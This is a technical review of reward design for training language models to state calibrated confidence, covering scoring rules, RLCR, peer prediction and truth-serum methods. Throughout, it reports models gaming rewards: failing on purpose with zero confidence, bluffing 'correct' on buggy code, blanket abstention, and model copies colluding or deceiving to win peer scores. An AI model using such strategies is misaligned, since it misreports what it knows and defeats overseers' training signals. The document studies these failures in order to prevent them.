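A likelihood reward trains probabilities that users rarely see and that can be a poor guide to whether an answer is right, because a model has usually settled on its answer by the end of a long trace. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model they had trained with a binary reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. The average probability of the model's answer tokens was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 72% of the time, but it differed from the actual frequency of right answers by 0.36 on average.

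The model can instead write a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 next to its answer. A verifier marks the answer, and the model earns $f(c)$ if the answer is right and $g(c)$ if it is wrong. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$E(c,p)=p\,f(c)+(1-p)\,g(c).$$

A designer wants the model to get the highest expected reward by stating a confidence $c$ equal to $p$, the probability that its answer is correct, and also wants answers with a higher $p$ to earn more. Proper scoring rules guarantee only the first. Unlike a weather forecaster, who cannot change the weather to make it easier to predict, a model can make its own correctness easy to predict by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong.

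### Why a proper score is not enough

Under the Brier score alone, a correct answer with stated confidence $c$ earns $f(c)=-(1-c)^2$, and a wrong one earns $g(c)=-c^2$. An attempt with a 0.6 chance of success and a stated confidence of 0.6 earns $-0.6\times0.4=-0.24$ on average. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0, the highest possible reward. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model they had already trained for accuracy. The model's accuracy fell to zero, and its calibration became perfect.

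Their remedy, RLCR, adds 1 for a correct answer. The expected reward of an honest attempt is then

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2,$$

which is 0.36 at $p=0.6$, while failing on purpose still earns 0. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the best policy gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability.

The same repair fails for the log score. With a bonus of 1, an honest attempt at $p=0.6$ earns $0.6+0.6\log0.6+0.4\log0.4=-0.07$, so failing on purpose still earns more. With a bonus of 5, failing on purpose earns more only when the chance of success is below about 2%. Larger bonuses lower this threshold, but no finite bonus eliminates it.

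In a small task built by Damani and colleagues, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give the invalid answer −1. With the log score, it learned to answer −1 with confidence 0 almost every time. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time, and its stated confidence was close to its actual success rate. Judged only on calibration, the model trained with the log score would look better, even though it almost never gave a valid answer.

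### Which reward schemes resist deliberate failure

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out exactly which pairs of functions avoid this problem. They require that confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one, that honest confidence is a best report, and that the honest expected reward never falls as $p$ rises. For smooth $f$ and $g$, a scheme meets all three conditions exactly when

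$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}\le 0\quad\text{for all }c,\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0)\ge g(0),$$

where the values at 0 are limits. If the common ratio is strictly negative, honesty is the only best report.

The equation on the left makes the expected reward flat at $c=p$, and the sign ensures that this point is a maximum. The condition at 0 comes from the expected reward for reporting honestly, $G(p)=p\,f(p)+(1-p)\,g(p)$, whose slope is $f(p)-g(p)$. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises, this slope is smallest at 0, so checking it there is enough.

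$G$ is also the convex curve that generates the scoring rule. Any convex $G$ makes honest reporting optimal, but $G$ must also never decrease, or the model can gain by failing deliberately. The Brier score's curve, $p^2-p$, decreases until $p=1/2$. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer adds $p$ to the curve, giving $p^2$, which never decreases on $[0,1]$.

If the Brier term has weight $k$, then $f(0)-g(0)=1-k$, so the weight can be at most 1, which is the value RLCR uses. With a weight of 2, the honest expected reward is $2p^2-p$, and failing gives a higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below one half. For the log score at weight 1, Tan and colleagues report a corresponding threshold of 0.648. No positive weight makes the log score safe over the whole range, but a weight of $1/\log 202$, about 0.19, is safe for confidences above 1/203. A designer could therefore use that weight and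 clip the stated confidence from below at 1/203.

The characterisation can be stated equivalently in terms of abstention. Tan and colleagues take this form from the behavioural calibration framework of Adam Kalai and coauthors, which scores answers like an exam. A right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. With $t=0.75$, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a student who is 75% sure has an expected score of 0, the same as for a blank.

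Now suppose that a student faces many such exams with different thresholds, and that a stated confidence of $c$ means answering on every exam with a threshold below $c$ and leaving the others blank. If threshold $t$ has weight $w(t)\ge0$, the total reward is

$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

Tan and colleagues prove that every scheme of this form meets their conditions. They also prove the converse, except that a scheme may add one constant to the reward for right answers and another to the reward for wrong answers, provided the constant for right answers is at least as large. RLCR corresponds to the weights $w(t)=2(1-t)$, which emphasise low thresholds. The binary reward is the limiting case with all the weight at $t=0$. This is an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, so a student has no reason to leave a question blank.

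Equal weights give $f(c)=c$ and $g(c)=c+\log(1-c)$, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. It penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. For a true probability of 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05, whereas under RLCR either lowers it by 0.04. A designer can use the weights to choose which error to penalize more while keeping honest reporting optimal.

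All of these results treat the verifier's mark as the outcome. If the verifier makes mistakes, the best report is the probability that the verifier will mark the answer correct, which can differ from the probability that the answer is correct.

### When gaming appears in training

Tan and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath, and on two versions of HotpotQA. The modified version omits two randomly chosen passages, so some questions lack the evidence needed to answer them. The table gives percent accuracy on the hardest questions unless otherwise noted.

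| Reward | Does failing ever pay? | BigMath | DeepMath | Modified HotpotQA, easy / hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 / 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Brier score only | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + log score | Yes | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 / 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | Yes | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 / 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | Only for tiny $p$ | 31.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 / 20.9 | 65.4 |
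| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | No | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 / 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Brier-log hybrid | No | 31.7 | 29.2 | 61.1 / 19.2 | 64.4 |

The two schemes that combine correctness with too heavy a penalty reduced accuracy to zero on DeepMath, but on modified HotpotQA the model gave up on only some questions. With the Brier term doubled, it lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The log score reduced accuracy more than the doubled Brier term did, as expected from its higher threshold. By the end of these runs, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

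On BigMath and ordinary HotpotQA, the same two rewards did little harm, even though the model was right on only about a third of the hardest BigMath questions. The theory shows that there is an incentive to fail but doesn't predict whether a model will learn to act on it in training. A model has to produce some low-confidence failures before reinforcement learning can make them more common, which may partly explain why the results vary. Damani and colleagues also found no collapse when they trained their larger model on modified HotpotQA with correctness plus the log score. That model scored 59.5% on ordinary HotpotQA questions, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. Tan and colleagues leave open when gaming appears.

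The hybrid's poor result on DeepMath is harder to reconcile with the theory, since failing on purpose never increases the reward under that scheme. But the hybrid gives only a weak incentive to succeed on hard questions. At a stated confidence of $c = 0.3$, a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one under the binary reward, 0.6 more under RLCR (in general, $2c$), and only 0.36 more under the hybrid. A model that honestly reports low confidence on hard problems therefore has less incentive to solve them, even though solving them remains optimal.

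### What RLCR does to accuracy and calibration

In the main RLCR experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then stated its confidence. Damani and colleagues trained it on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions and, separately, on 15,000 BigMath problems. They compared it with a model trained on the binary reward, and with a second full-size model trained afterwards to predict whether the binary-reward model's answers were right.

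The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by the expected calibration error. This error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across ten bins of answers, grouped by confidence. The separate predictor does not change the answers, so its column gives only the error.

| Training and test data | Binary reward | Binary reward + separate predictor | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 63.0 / 0.37 | 0.07 | 62.1 / 0.03 |
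| HotpotQA, six other tests | 53.9 / 0.46 | 0.24 | 56.2 / 0.21 |
| BigMath, three mathematics tests | 72.9 / 0.26 | 0.10 | 72.7 / 0.10 |
| BigMath, five other tests | 52.5 / 0.49 | 0.33 | 50.9 / 0.25 |

RLCR clearly produces better confidence estimates than training only for correctness. Its advantage over a separate predictor is smaller, and on mathematics the predictor was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67. However, RLCR needs only one model and did better on unfamiliar tasks. Its error on those tasks was still above 0.2, which is too large for a user to treat the stated confidence as accurate. The model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers also sometimes added up to more than 1.

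Most of the gain comes from the reward, not from the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the binary-reward model to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. They also trained a model on an abstention reward that gave 0.5 for "I don't know", and its error was 0.31 when they later asked it for confidences. That reward has a single threshold, so it only teaches a model whether its chance of success is above or below one half.

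### Training confidence separately from the answer

RLCR preserves accuracy in some experiments but not others. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on five benchmarks. On the AIME 2024 competition, the model scored 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with the binary reward, stating its confidence in both cases. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems, but RLCR also scored lower on a programming test, with 26.7% against 32.0%. It lost no accuracy on the easier MATH-500. One would expect this pattern if low confidence weakens the incentive to solve hard problems.

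Ma and colleagues offer a different explanation. They assume that a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Making right answers more likely then raises its average confidence, but an overconfident model needs to lower it. They prove that the gradients for accuracy and calibration therefore point partly against each other.

The proof holds fixed the accuracy that confidence is supposed to match. If accuracy can also change, the same calculation gives a less worrying result. To first order, a step towards higher accuracy raises accuracy in proportion to the variance of correctness, and average confidence in proportion to the covariance of correctness and confidence. The covariance can't exceed the variance, because confidence lies between 0 and 1. If the model is overconfident, the step therefore narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, or at worst leaves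 it unchanged. Raising accuracy conflicts with lowering confidence, but it can still improve an overconfident model's calibration.

A simpler reason to separate the two objectives is that a model cannot gain from failing on purpose if the confidence reward never updates the tokens that produce the answer. In Ma and colleagues' DCPO method, the response ends with a separate confidence block. The correctness reward updates only the reasoning and the answer, and the confidence reward updates only the confidence block. Damani and colleagues had tried a similar separation, using the Brier score to update only the uncertainty analysis and the confidence. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0% instead of falling to zero. The separation is incomplete because the same weights produce all the tokens.

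DCPO also changes the target for confidence. A single answer is either right or wrong, which makes for a noisy signal, so the target mixes the answer's own correctness with the share of right answers among all attempts at the prompt:

$$r_{\text{conf}}=-\Big|\,c-\big(\lambda\,\bar R+(1-\lambda)\,R\big)\Big|,$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar R$ is the group's average, and $\lambda$ sets the mix.

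Ma and colleagues prove that the best confidence to state under a strictly proper score is the success rate, but their reward uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is not proper. The target is a weighted average of the attempt's correctness (1 or 0) and the success rate, with weight $\lambda$ on the success rate. Suppose 70% of the attempts are right and the model cannot tell which. With $\lambda=0$, claiming certainty gives an average penalty of 0.30, while the honest report of 0.7 gives 0.42. With $\lambda=0.5$, the best report is 0.85. Only $\lambda=1$ makes 0.7 optimal, and then right and wrong answers to the same question have the same target. Squaring the difference would make 0.7 optimal for every $\lambda$, because the target always averages 0.7.

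DCPO still worked well in practice. It averaged 60.8% accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Most of its advantage over RLCR is in accuracy. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation but kept the other changes, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error rose to 0.258. When they used the group average as the only target, accuracy was almost unchanged but calibration error was 0.209, so the individual marks evidently carry useful information.

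Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep a single reward but ask the model for two confidences, $c_a$ in the answer and $c_r$ in the reasoning. They start from RLCR's reward and subtract $\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a-c_r)^2$ if the answer is right and $\lambda_{\text{neg}}c_r^2$ if it is wrong. They want the model to express high confidence only when the reasoning supports it. However, the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound, so training can tie $c_r$ only to whether the final answer is right.

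The combination is also not proper. If both weights equal $\lambda$, setting the derivatives to zero gives the best reports as

$$c_r=p\,c_a,\qquad c_a=\frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}.$$

For $p=0.7$ and $\lambda=1$, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.58 for the answer and 0.40 for the reasoning. Failing on purpose would still lower the expected reward, because its value at the optimum is $p\,c_a$, which rises with $p$.

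Lee and Lee trained three models on BigMath. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on six mathematics tests was 56.9% with the binary reward, 54.8% with RLCR and 56.5% with RL-ARC. The calibration errors were 0.40, 0.22 and 0.18, respectively. On a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1, RLCR lowered accuracy by more than seven points and RL-ARC by less than three. RL-ARC also had the lowest calibration error on unfamiliar tasks. With the Qwen2.5 model, its error was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR.

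The benefit of RL-ARC seems to come from how the extra penalty affects training, not from shifting the optimum toward underconfidence to offset overconfidence. In the ablation, the version with only the penalty for wrong answers had the lowest error on unfamiliar tasks, 0.15, even though its best $c_r$ is 0 and its best $c_a$ is the honest $p$. Honesty is also optimal with only the term for right answers, and that version's error was 0.21.

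A model can also report probabilities without generating text. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) built a model that takes a question with a fixed list of options and outputs a probability for each. Before producing these probabilities, it passes its internal state through the same layers up to eight times. They trained it on the sum of the log loss and the Brier loss. Neither loss rewards deliberate failure here, because the score covers the whole distribution over the listed options and the model gives no separate answer that it could get wrong on purpose.

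On about 10,000 test decisions, the model reached 72.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.093. Without the Brier loss, accuracy was 71.6% and calibration error was 0.104. Reinforcement learning on outcomes, after a short supervised start, gave 71.7% and 0.076. Fitting a single temperature on labelled development data, which softens all the probabilities by the same rule, lowered the original model's calibration error to 0.026. When labelled data similar to the eventual use are available, correcting the probabilities after training can reduce calibration error more than switching between these training objectives.

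### Forecasts of real events

The problem of deliberate failure also disappears when someone else chooses the event. If the question is whether a bill will pass by June, the model reports only a probability, and for most public events its forecast does not affect the outcome. A proper score is then enough, and no bonus for correctness is needed.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a randomly chosen date and stated a probability, and the reward was minus the Brier loss. They went through the questions in chronological order, and only once, because the model learned the outcomes themselves from repeated passes. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates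 later than the last outcome in the training data.

Under standard GRPO the model became badly overconfident despite the proper reward. It put 39.3% of its forecasts in the top or bottom tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the share was 7.9%.

A small example shows why dividing by the standard deviation matters. Suppose an event has probability 0.9, and half the attempts in a group report 0.9 while the other half report 1. A report of 1 scores 0.01 higher than a report of 0.9 if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't, so the honest report scores higher on average. After the rewards are divided by their standard deviation, however, a report of 1 has an advantage of +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. Its average advantage is +0.8, so training pushes the model towards certainty. Damani and colleagues and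 Tan and colleagues also left out the division in their experiments, but Ma and colleagues kept it.

Removing the division made training unstable. Some responses mixed Chinese with English or broke into fragments, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for unreadable text and missing explanations. Their best system used a learned baseline instead of the group mean, another 100,000 generated questions, and an ensemble of seven forecasts. It had a Brier loss of 0.190 and a calibration error of 0.062, compared with 0.202 and 0.093 for OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, and 0.215 and 0.089 for the starting model. The market's prices were still clearly better, at 0.151 and 0.043.

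### Claims that no checker can confirm

All the schemes so far require someone to eventually learn whether the answer was right. But sometimes a verifier can confirm only one of the possible answers. For example, tests can show that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what a model learns when its reward comes from such a verifier.

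In the programming task, the model reads a Python function and answers "correct" or "buggy". The answer "correct" always earns $b$. The answer "buggy" must include an input on which the function fails, and earns $r$ if a checker confirms the failure and nothing otherwise. When the function is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff that is certain to earn $b$. An honest attempt to find a failing input succeeds with probability $p$, so its expected reward is $pr$.

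If a group of attempts at a buggy program contains both answers, the average update favours honesty when $pr/b>1$ and bluffing when $pr/b<1$. Before reinforcement learning, 73.5% of one code model's counterexamples were valid, so a proven bug has to pay at least 1.36 times as much as an unproven "correct". This comparison leaves out the programs that really are correct. Training on them also makes the answer "correct" more likely, and the effect carries over to buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to first order and with these carry-over effects averaged, a training step makes the model more honest exactly when

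$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa.$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both answers, and $\kappa$ measures the pull from correct programs. During training, the success rate rises as the model gets better at finding counterexamples, and $\kappa$ falls as the model's answers on correct programs settle. A run just above the threshold can therefore become less honest before it recovers.

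They tested the prediction on two code models, on logic problems with an exact checker, and on school mathematics where the model could answer "I don't know". In seven conditions, honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run with $pr/b$ above 1, where $p$ is the success rate before training. It also had not collapsed in some runs with $pr/b$ slightly below 1. When $pr/b$ was 0.95 on the simpler logic problems, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%.

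Some runs recover because the checker gives the model a chance to improve its proof attempts before bluffing replaces them. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a control experiment, in which they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The expected reward was the same at the start, but better proofs no longer increased it. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checker runs survived and two ended in between.

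The mathematics task connects this result to abstention thresholds. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one cost $\lambda$, and "I don't know" earned nothing. Raising all three rewards by $\lambda$ leaves the incentives unchanged, and it turns abstaining into a sure payment of $\lambda$ and answering into a gamble between $1+\lambda$ and 0. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the two options have equal expected reward at $\lambda=p/(1-p)$. The model initially solved 70.1% of the problems, which puts this threshold at about 2.3. At a penalty of about 9, two runs ended with the model answering at most a fifth of the test problems. A model that could tell which problems it was likely to solve should decline only the others, but training can push it towards declining in general.

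A larger reward for the honest answer is not always better either. When $pr/b$ was 3, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, neither model showed such a loss by the end of training. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a large reward and lowering it once the success rate has risen. On the harder logic problems, three runs on this schedule stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92, calculated from the original success rate. When training used that ratio from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, then recovered to at most 47%.

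The collapsed models could still recognise the right answer. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell whether a statement in the logic task was derivable. In ten models that had learned to bluff on the simpler problems, the same probe still ranked derivable statements above underivable ones 92% to 99% of the time.

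## Rewards when there is no reference answer

In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, a checker could confirm at least some of the answers. For many questions, a designer has no checker or reference answer, and no later event will reveal the answer, so the reward has to come from the outputs of models. The designer can score a model's answer against other models' answers, as in peer prediction. The designer can also reward the model for its own confidence, or for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Economists have proved that peer prediction can make honesty a best strategy under strong assumptions, but there is no comparable result for rewarding a model's own confidence.

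### Treating a report as a forecast

Suppose two models check claims, 90% of which are true. Each model is correct 80% of the time, and the models err independently. On a given claim, both return "true" with probability 0.58, both return "false" with probability 0.10, and their results differ with probability 0.32.

A reward of 1 for agreement would not encourage honest reports here. When a model's check returns "false", its peer will still report "true" with probability 0.62, because most claims are true. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by reporting "true".

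Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, avoids this by treating each report as a forecast of the peer's report. The mechanism takes a model's report, say "false", and works out what a model with that result should expect from its peer, which is "true" with probability 0.62 and "false" with 0.38. It then scores this forecast against the peer's actual report with the log score. Subtracting the logarithm of the base rate of the peer's report gives these payments:

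| Model's report | Peer reports "true" | Peer reports "false" |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| "False" | −0.18 | 0.39 |

Agreement on the rare answer now earns a much larger reward than agreement on the common one. A model whose check returned "false" receives an average reward of 0.037 for reporting "false" and −0.036 for reporting "true". If the check returned "true", the average is 0.005 for reporting "true" and −0.060 for reporting "false". Honest reporting has the higher average reward in both cases because the log score is strictly proper and the honest report corresponds to the model's real belief about its peer. The argument requires that the peer is honest and that the mechanism has access to the probabilities.

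The mechanism elicits the result of the check, not the model's best guess. These differ when the result is "false", because the base rate of true claims is so high that the claim is still 69% likely to be true.

### Agreement without information

Honest reporting is an equilibrium of this scheme, meaning that neither model gains by deviating alone. Another equilibrium is for both models to report "false" on every claim without checking anything, which gives each a reward of 0.39 every time. Honest checking gives an average reward of only 0.013.

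A designer can remove this incentive by estimating the probabilities from the models' reports on many claims. If both models always report "false", the forecast is no better than the base rate, and the payment is $\log 1=0$. For honest models, the average payment is the mutual information between their reports. Yuqing Kong's *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) calls a mechanism dominantly truthful if honesty maximises a participant's expected payment whatever the others do, and pays strictly more than uninformative reporting when the others are honest. Paying the mutual information meets this standard because distorting a report cannot add information about the peer's report (the data-processing inequality).

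Estimating mutual information is harder. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that it is not a polynomial in the joint probabilities, so no estimate from a fixed number of tasks is exactly right on average. Kong's earlier *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) replaces it with a determinant, which is a polynomial. For the two models above, the matrix of joint probabilities has the determinant

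$$\det\begin{pmatrix}0.58&0.16\\0.16&0.10\end{pmatrix}=0.58\times0.10-0.16^2=0.032.$$

If a model distorts its reports, the distortion multiplies this matrix by the matrix of distortion probabilities, so the determinants multiply too. Reversing a random tenth of the reports multiplies the determinant by 0.8, and always giving the same answer makes it zero. No distortion can increase the determinant's absolute value.

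The mechanism splits the tasks into two batches, counts how often each pair of reports occurs in each batch, and uses the product of the two count matrices' determinants as the reward. On average, this product is proportional to the square of the true determinant. With $C$ possible answers, the mechanism needs at least $2C$ tasks, so four are enough for true-or-false claims. But the reward is very noisy. With four claims in the example, it is nonzero only about 3% of the time and sometimes negative.

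Neither mutual information nor the squared determinant can detect swapped labels, because neither changes when both models report the opposite of what they found. Telling the two cases apart requires outside knowledge. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020), one bit is enough: whether more than half of the claims are true.

### Correcting for a peer's mistakes

The mechanisms above elicit one of a few possible answers. Surrogate scoring rules elicit probabilities, by using a peer's report as a noisy reference and correcting the score for the noise. Let $S(p,y)$ be a proper score for the forecast $p$ when the truth is $y$, and suppose the peer's report $y'$ is wrong with probability $e<\tfrac12$ in either direction. The corrected score is

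$$\tilde S(p,y')=\frac{(1-e)\,S(p,y')-e\,S(p,1-y')}{1-2e}.$$

Averaged over the peer's errors, the corrected loss equals $S(p,y)$. For example, a forecast of 0.7 has a Brier loss of 0.09 if the claim is true. If the peer errs 20% of the time, the corrected loss is −0.043 when the peer reports "true" and 0.623 when the peer reports "false", so it still averages 0.09 over the peer's errors. The same correction would remove the distortion from random annotator errors, which otherwise make 0.8 the optimal probability for a known answer.

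Liu and colleagues estimate the error rates from the reports themselves, which requires many tasks and participants. Their scores reflected forecasters' true accuracy better than those of other peer prediction methods on 14 datasets of human forecasts. Their proof assumes that the tasks are independent and similar, that each participant uses the same strategy on every task, and that the participants' signals are independent given the truth.

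Independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet with language models. Liu and colleagues point out that no mechanism without access to the truth can guarantee honest forecasts if participants share information unrelated to the truth. Suppose both models in the example answered "true" if the claim had an even number of letters and "false" otherwise. Their reports would always agree, and if each answer came up half the time, the mutual information would be 0.69 nats, about fifty times the reward for honest checking. Copies of one model could coordinate like this unintentionally, for instance because they are all more likely to accept claims written in a confident tone or because they learned the same misconception.

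### Training with a weak expert

Peer prediction for free text needs probabilities for whole answers, and a language model can supply them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give one participant the role of source and another that of target. A separate model, the expert, predicts the target's answer $a_t$ with and without seeing the source's answer $a_s$, and the source earns

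$$\log \Pr(a_t\mid a_s)-\log\Pr(a_t).$$

This is the gain over a no-trace baseline from the earlier sections, with a peer's answer in place of the reference. (Some metrics for evaluating text also rely on mutual information in this way.)

Qiu and colleagues state two guarantees. If all participants and experts share one prior, honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If their priors differ but come from the same distribution, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the pool is large and varied. The required size depends on how strongly answers predict one another and how much the priors differ. If the bounds on these two quantities add up to 1 nat, about 720 experts and as many participants are enough for questions with four options, at a tolerance of 0.1 and a confidence of 95%. For free text of about a thousand characters, the formula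 gives roughly 800,000. Smaller pools may also be enough, but the second guarantee does not cover the training experiment, which used four participants and one expert.

The four participants were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which had instructions to deceive, and the expert was SmolLM, with 135 million parameters. The questions came from a pool of about 37,000 in 85 subjects. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and it recovered more than training on the judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model did.

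A weak expert may be an advantage. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert unable to solve the question relies more on the source's answer, so a misleading answer harms the expert's prediction more and receives a lower score. Across several participant models, the correlation between an answer's peer score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. When the larger model judged answers directly, its judgments had a correlation of 0.24 with correctness.

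The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also depended on the subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This could be because models mostly make different mistakes in mathematics but share many misconceptions about facts, although Qiu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Neither theorem rules out collusion. In a test with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones once they made up half of the group. A smaller expert with 360 million parameters did better, tending to give a participant a higher score for switching from deception to honesty even when the other three were deceptive.

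### Peer scores without a payment for honesty

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the determinant mechanism. One model generates answers, and several models from different families label each answer correct or incorrect. Each labelling model receives the determinant payment, summed over its peers, and the generator receives a reward when its answer matches the majority label. The method adjusts the probabilities each model assigns to its possible outputs without changing any weights.

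The truthfulness guarantee covers only the labelling models. The generator's reward is a majority vote, so the generator can be rewarded for an error that most of the labelling models share. Chen and colleagues also restrict the policies to a neighbourhood of a reference policy, such as truthful reporting. If the neighbourhood is small, this excludes swapped labels by assumption. They report accuracy gains of over 10% relative to existing methods on the question sets ARC, MMLU and GPQA, and report that 7-billion-parameter models match or beat some models with 65 billion parameters.

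Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, do change the weights. Three small models answer a question in turn, each seeing the previous answers, and the last answer serves as the group's reference. For every earlier answer, the method computes how much that answer raises its own author's log-probability of the reference. Call this gain $r$. Each model then trains on its own answer with weight

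$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{r/3}},$$

so an answer that predicts the reference well gets a smaller weight.

This is the opposite of rewarding informative answers. Training a model on its own samples with equal weights changes nothing on average, just as a constant baseline has no effect. With unequal weights, the update favours the answers with larger weights. If training treats $\alpha$ as a constant, it therefore reinforces the answers that predict the group's conclusion worst. A gradient that also passes through $\alpha$ would push the other way, and sampling that favours likely tokens would further reinforce answers that are already likely under the model.

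Whatever the cause, Feng and colleagues found that accuracy, averaged over the three models, rose by 3.0 points on simultaneous equations, 2.2 on numerical problems from MATH-500 and 4.3 on arithmetic word problems. They also measured how much accuracy each model would gain if the best available model picked among its answers, and this potential gain shrank by 26% to 40%. The models trained on the unlabelled questions of the benchmarks later used to test them, while the supervised baselines trained on 500 problems from another collection, so the comparison favours the peer method. The convergence theorem describes progress with a simple equation in which the group's signal always improves. Taken literally, this implies that every model eventually becomes perfect, but the gains levelled off in the experiments.

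### Answers that are commoner than predicted

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, needs neither many tasks nor a mechanism that knows the prior. It asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how the others will answer. If a fraction $\bar x_k$ of the group gives answer $k$, and the geometric mean of the predictions for $k$ is $\bar y_k$, each respondent who gave answer $k$ earns an information score of

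$$\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}.$$

The first term is positive when the answer is more common than the group predicted. A second term scores the prediction with a version of the log score.

Suppose a large group of models checks one of the claims from the earlier example. If the claim is false, 80% of the checks return "false", but the models predict on average that only 34% will, since even those whose own check returned "false" predict that most others will disagree. Reporting "false" then earns $\log(0.80/0.34)=0.85$ and reporting "true" earns −1.17. If the claim is true, "false" earns −0.19 and "true" earns 0.07. For a model whose check returned "false", the expected reward across both cases, given that result, is 0.13 for honestly reporting "false" and −0.31 for reporting "true".

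Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (August 2026) used this score as a reward in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt the user's opinion. The respondents are 64 responses by one model to a true-or-false question that comes with the user's view. All the responses come from the same weights and prompt, so they share a prior almost by construction. However, the score elicits the belief that training left in the model, which may be wrong.

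Mytsyk and colleagues assume that each response either reports an honest signal or follows the user, independently of that signal. Under this assumption, following the user earns less on average than honesty in a very large group whose predictions match its actual behaviour. Before the predictions have adjusted, responses that follow the user may look more common than predicted and earn more. Four of the five ablation runs that used some form of the serum did show a temporary rise in sycophancy early in training.

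A group cannot raise its information score above the honest level by all adopting the same answering rule, although reversing every answer earns the same score as honesty. Unanimous answers with matching predictions earn zero. This removes the reward for uninformative agreement, but the model can get stuck there because equal rewards provide no gradient.

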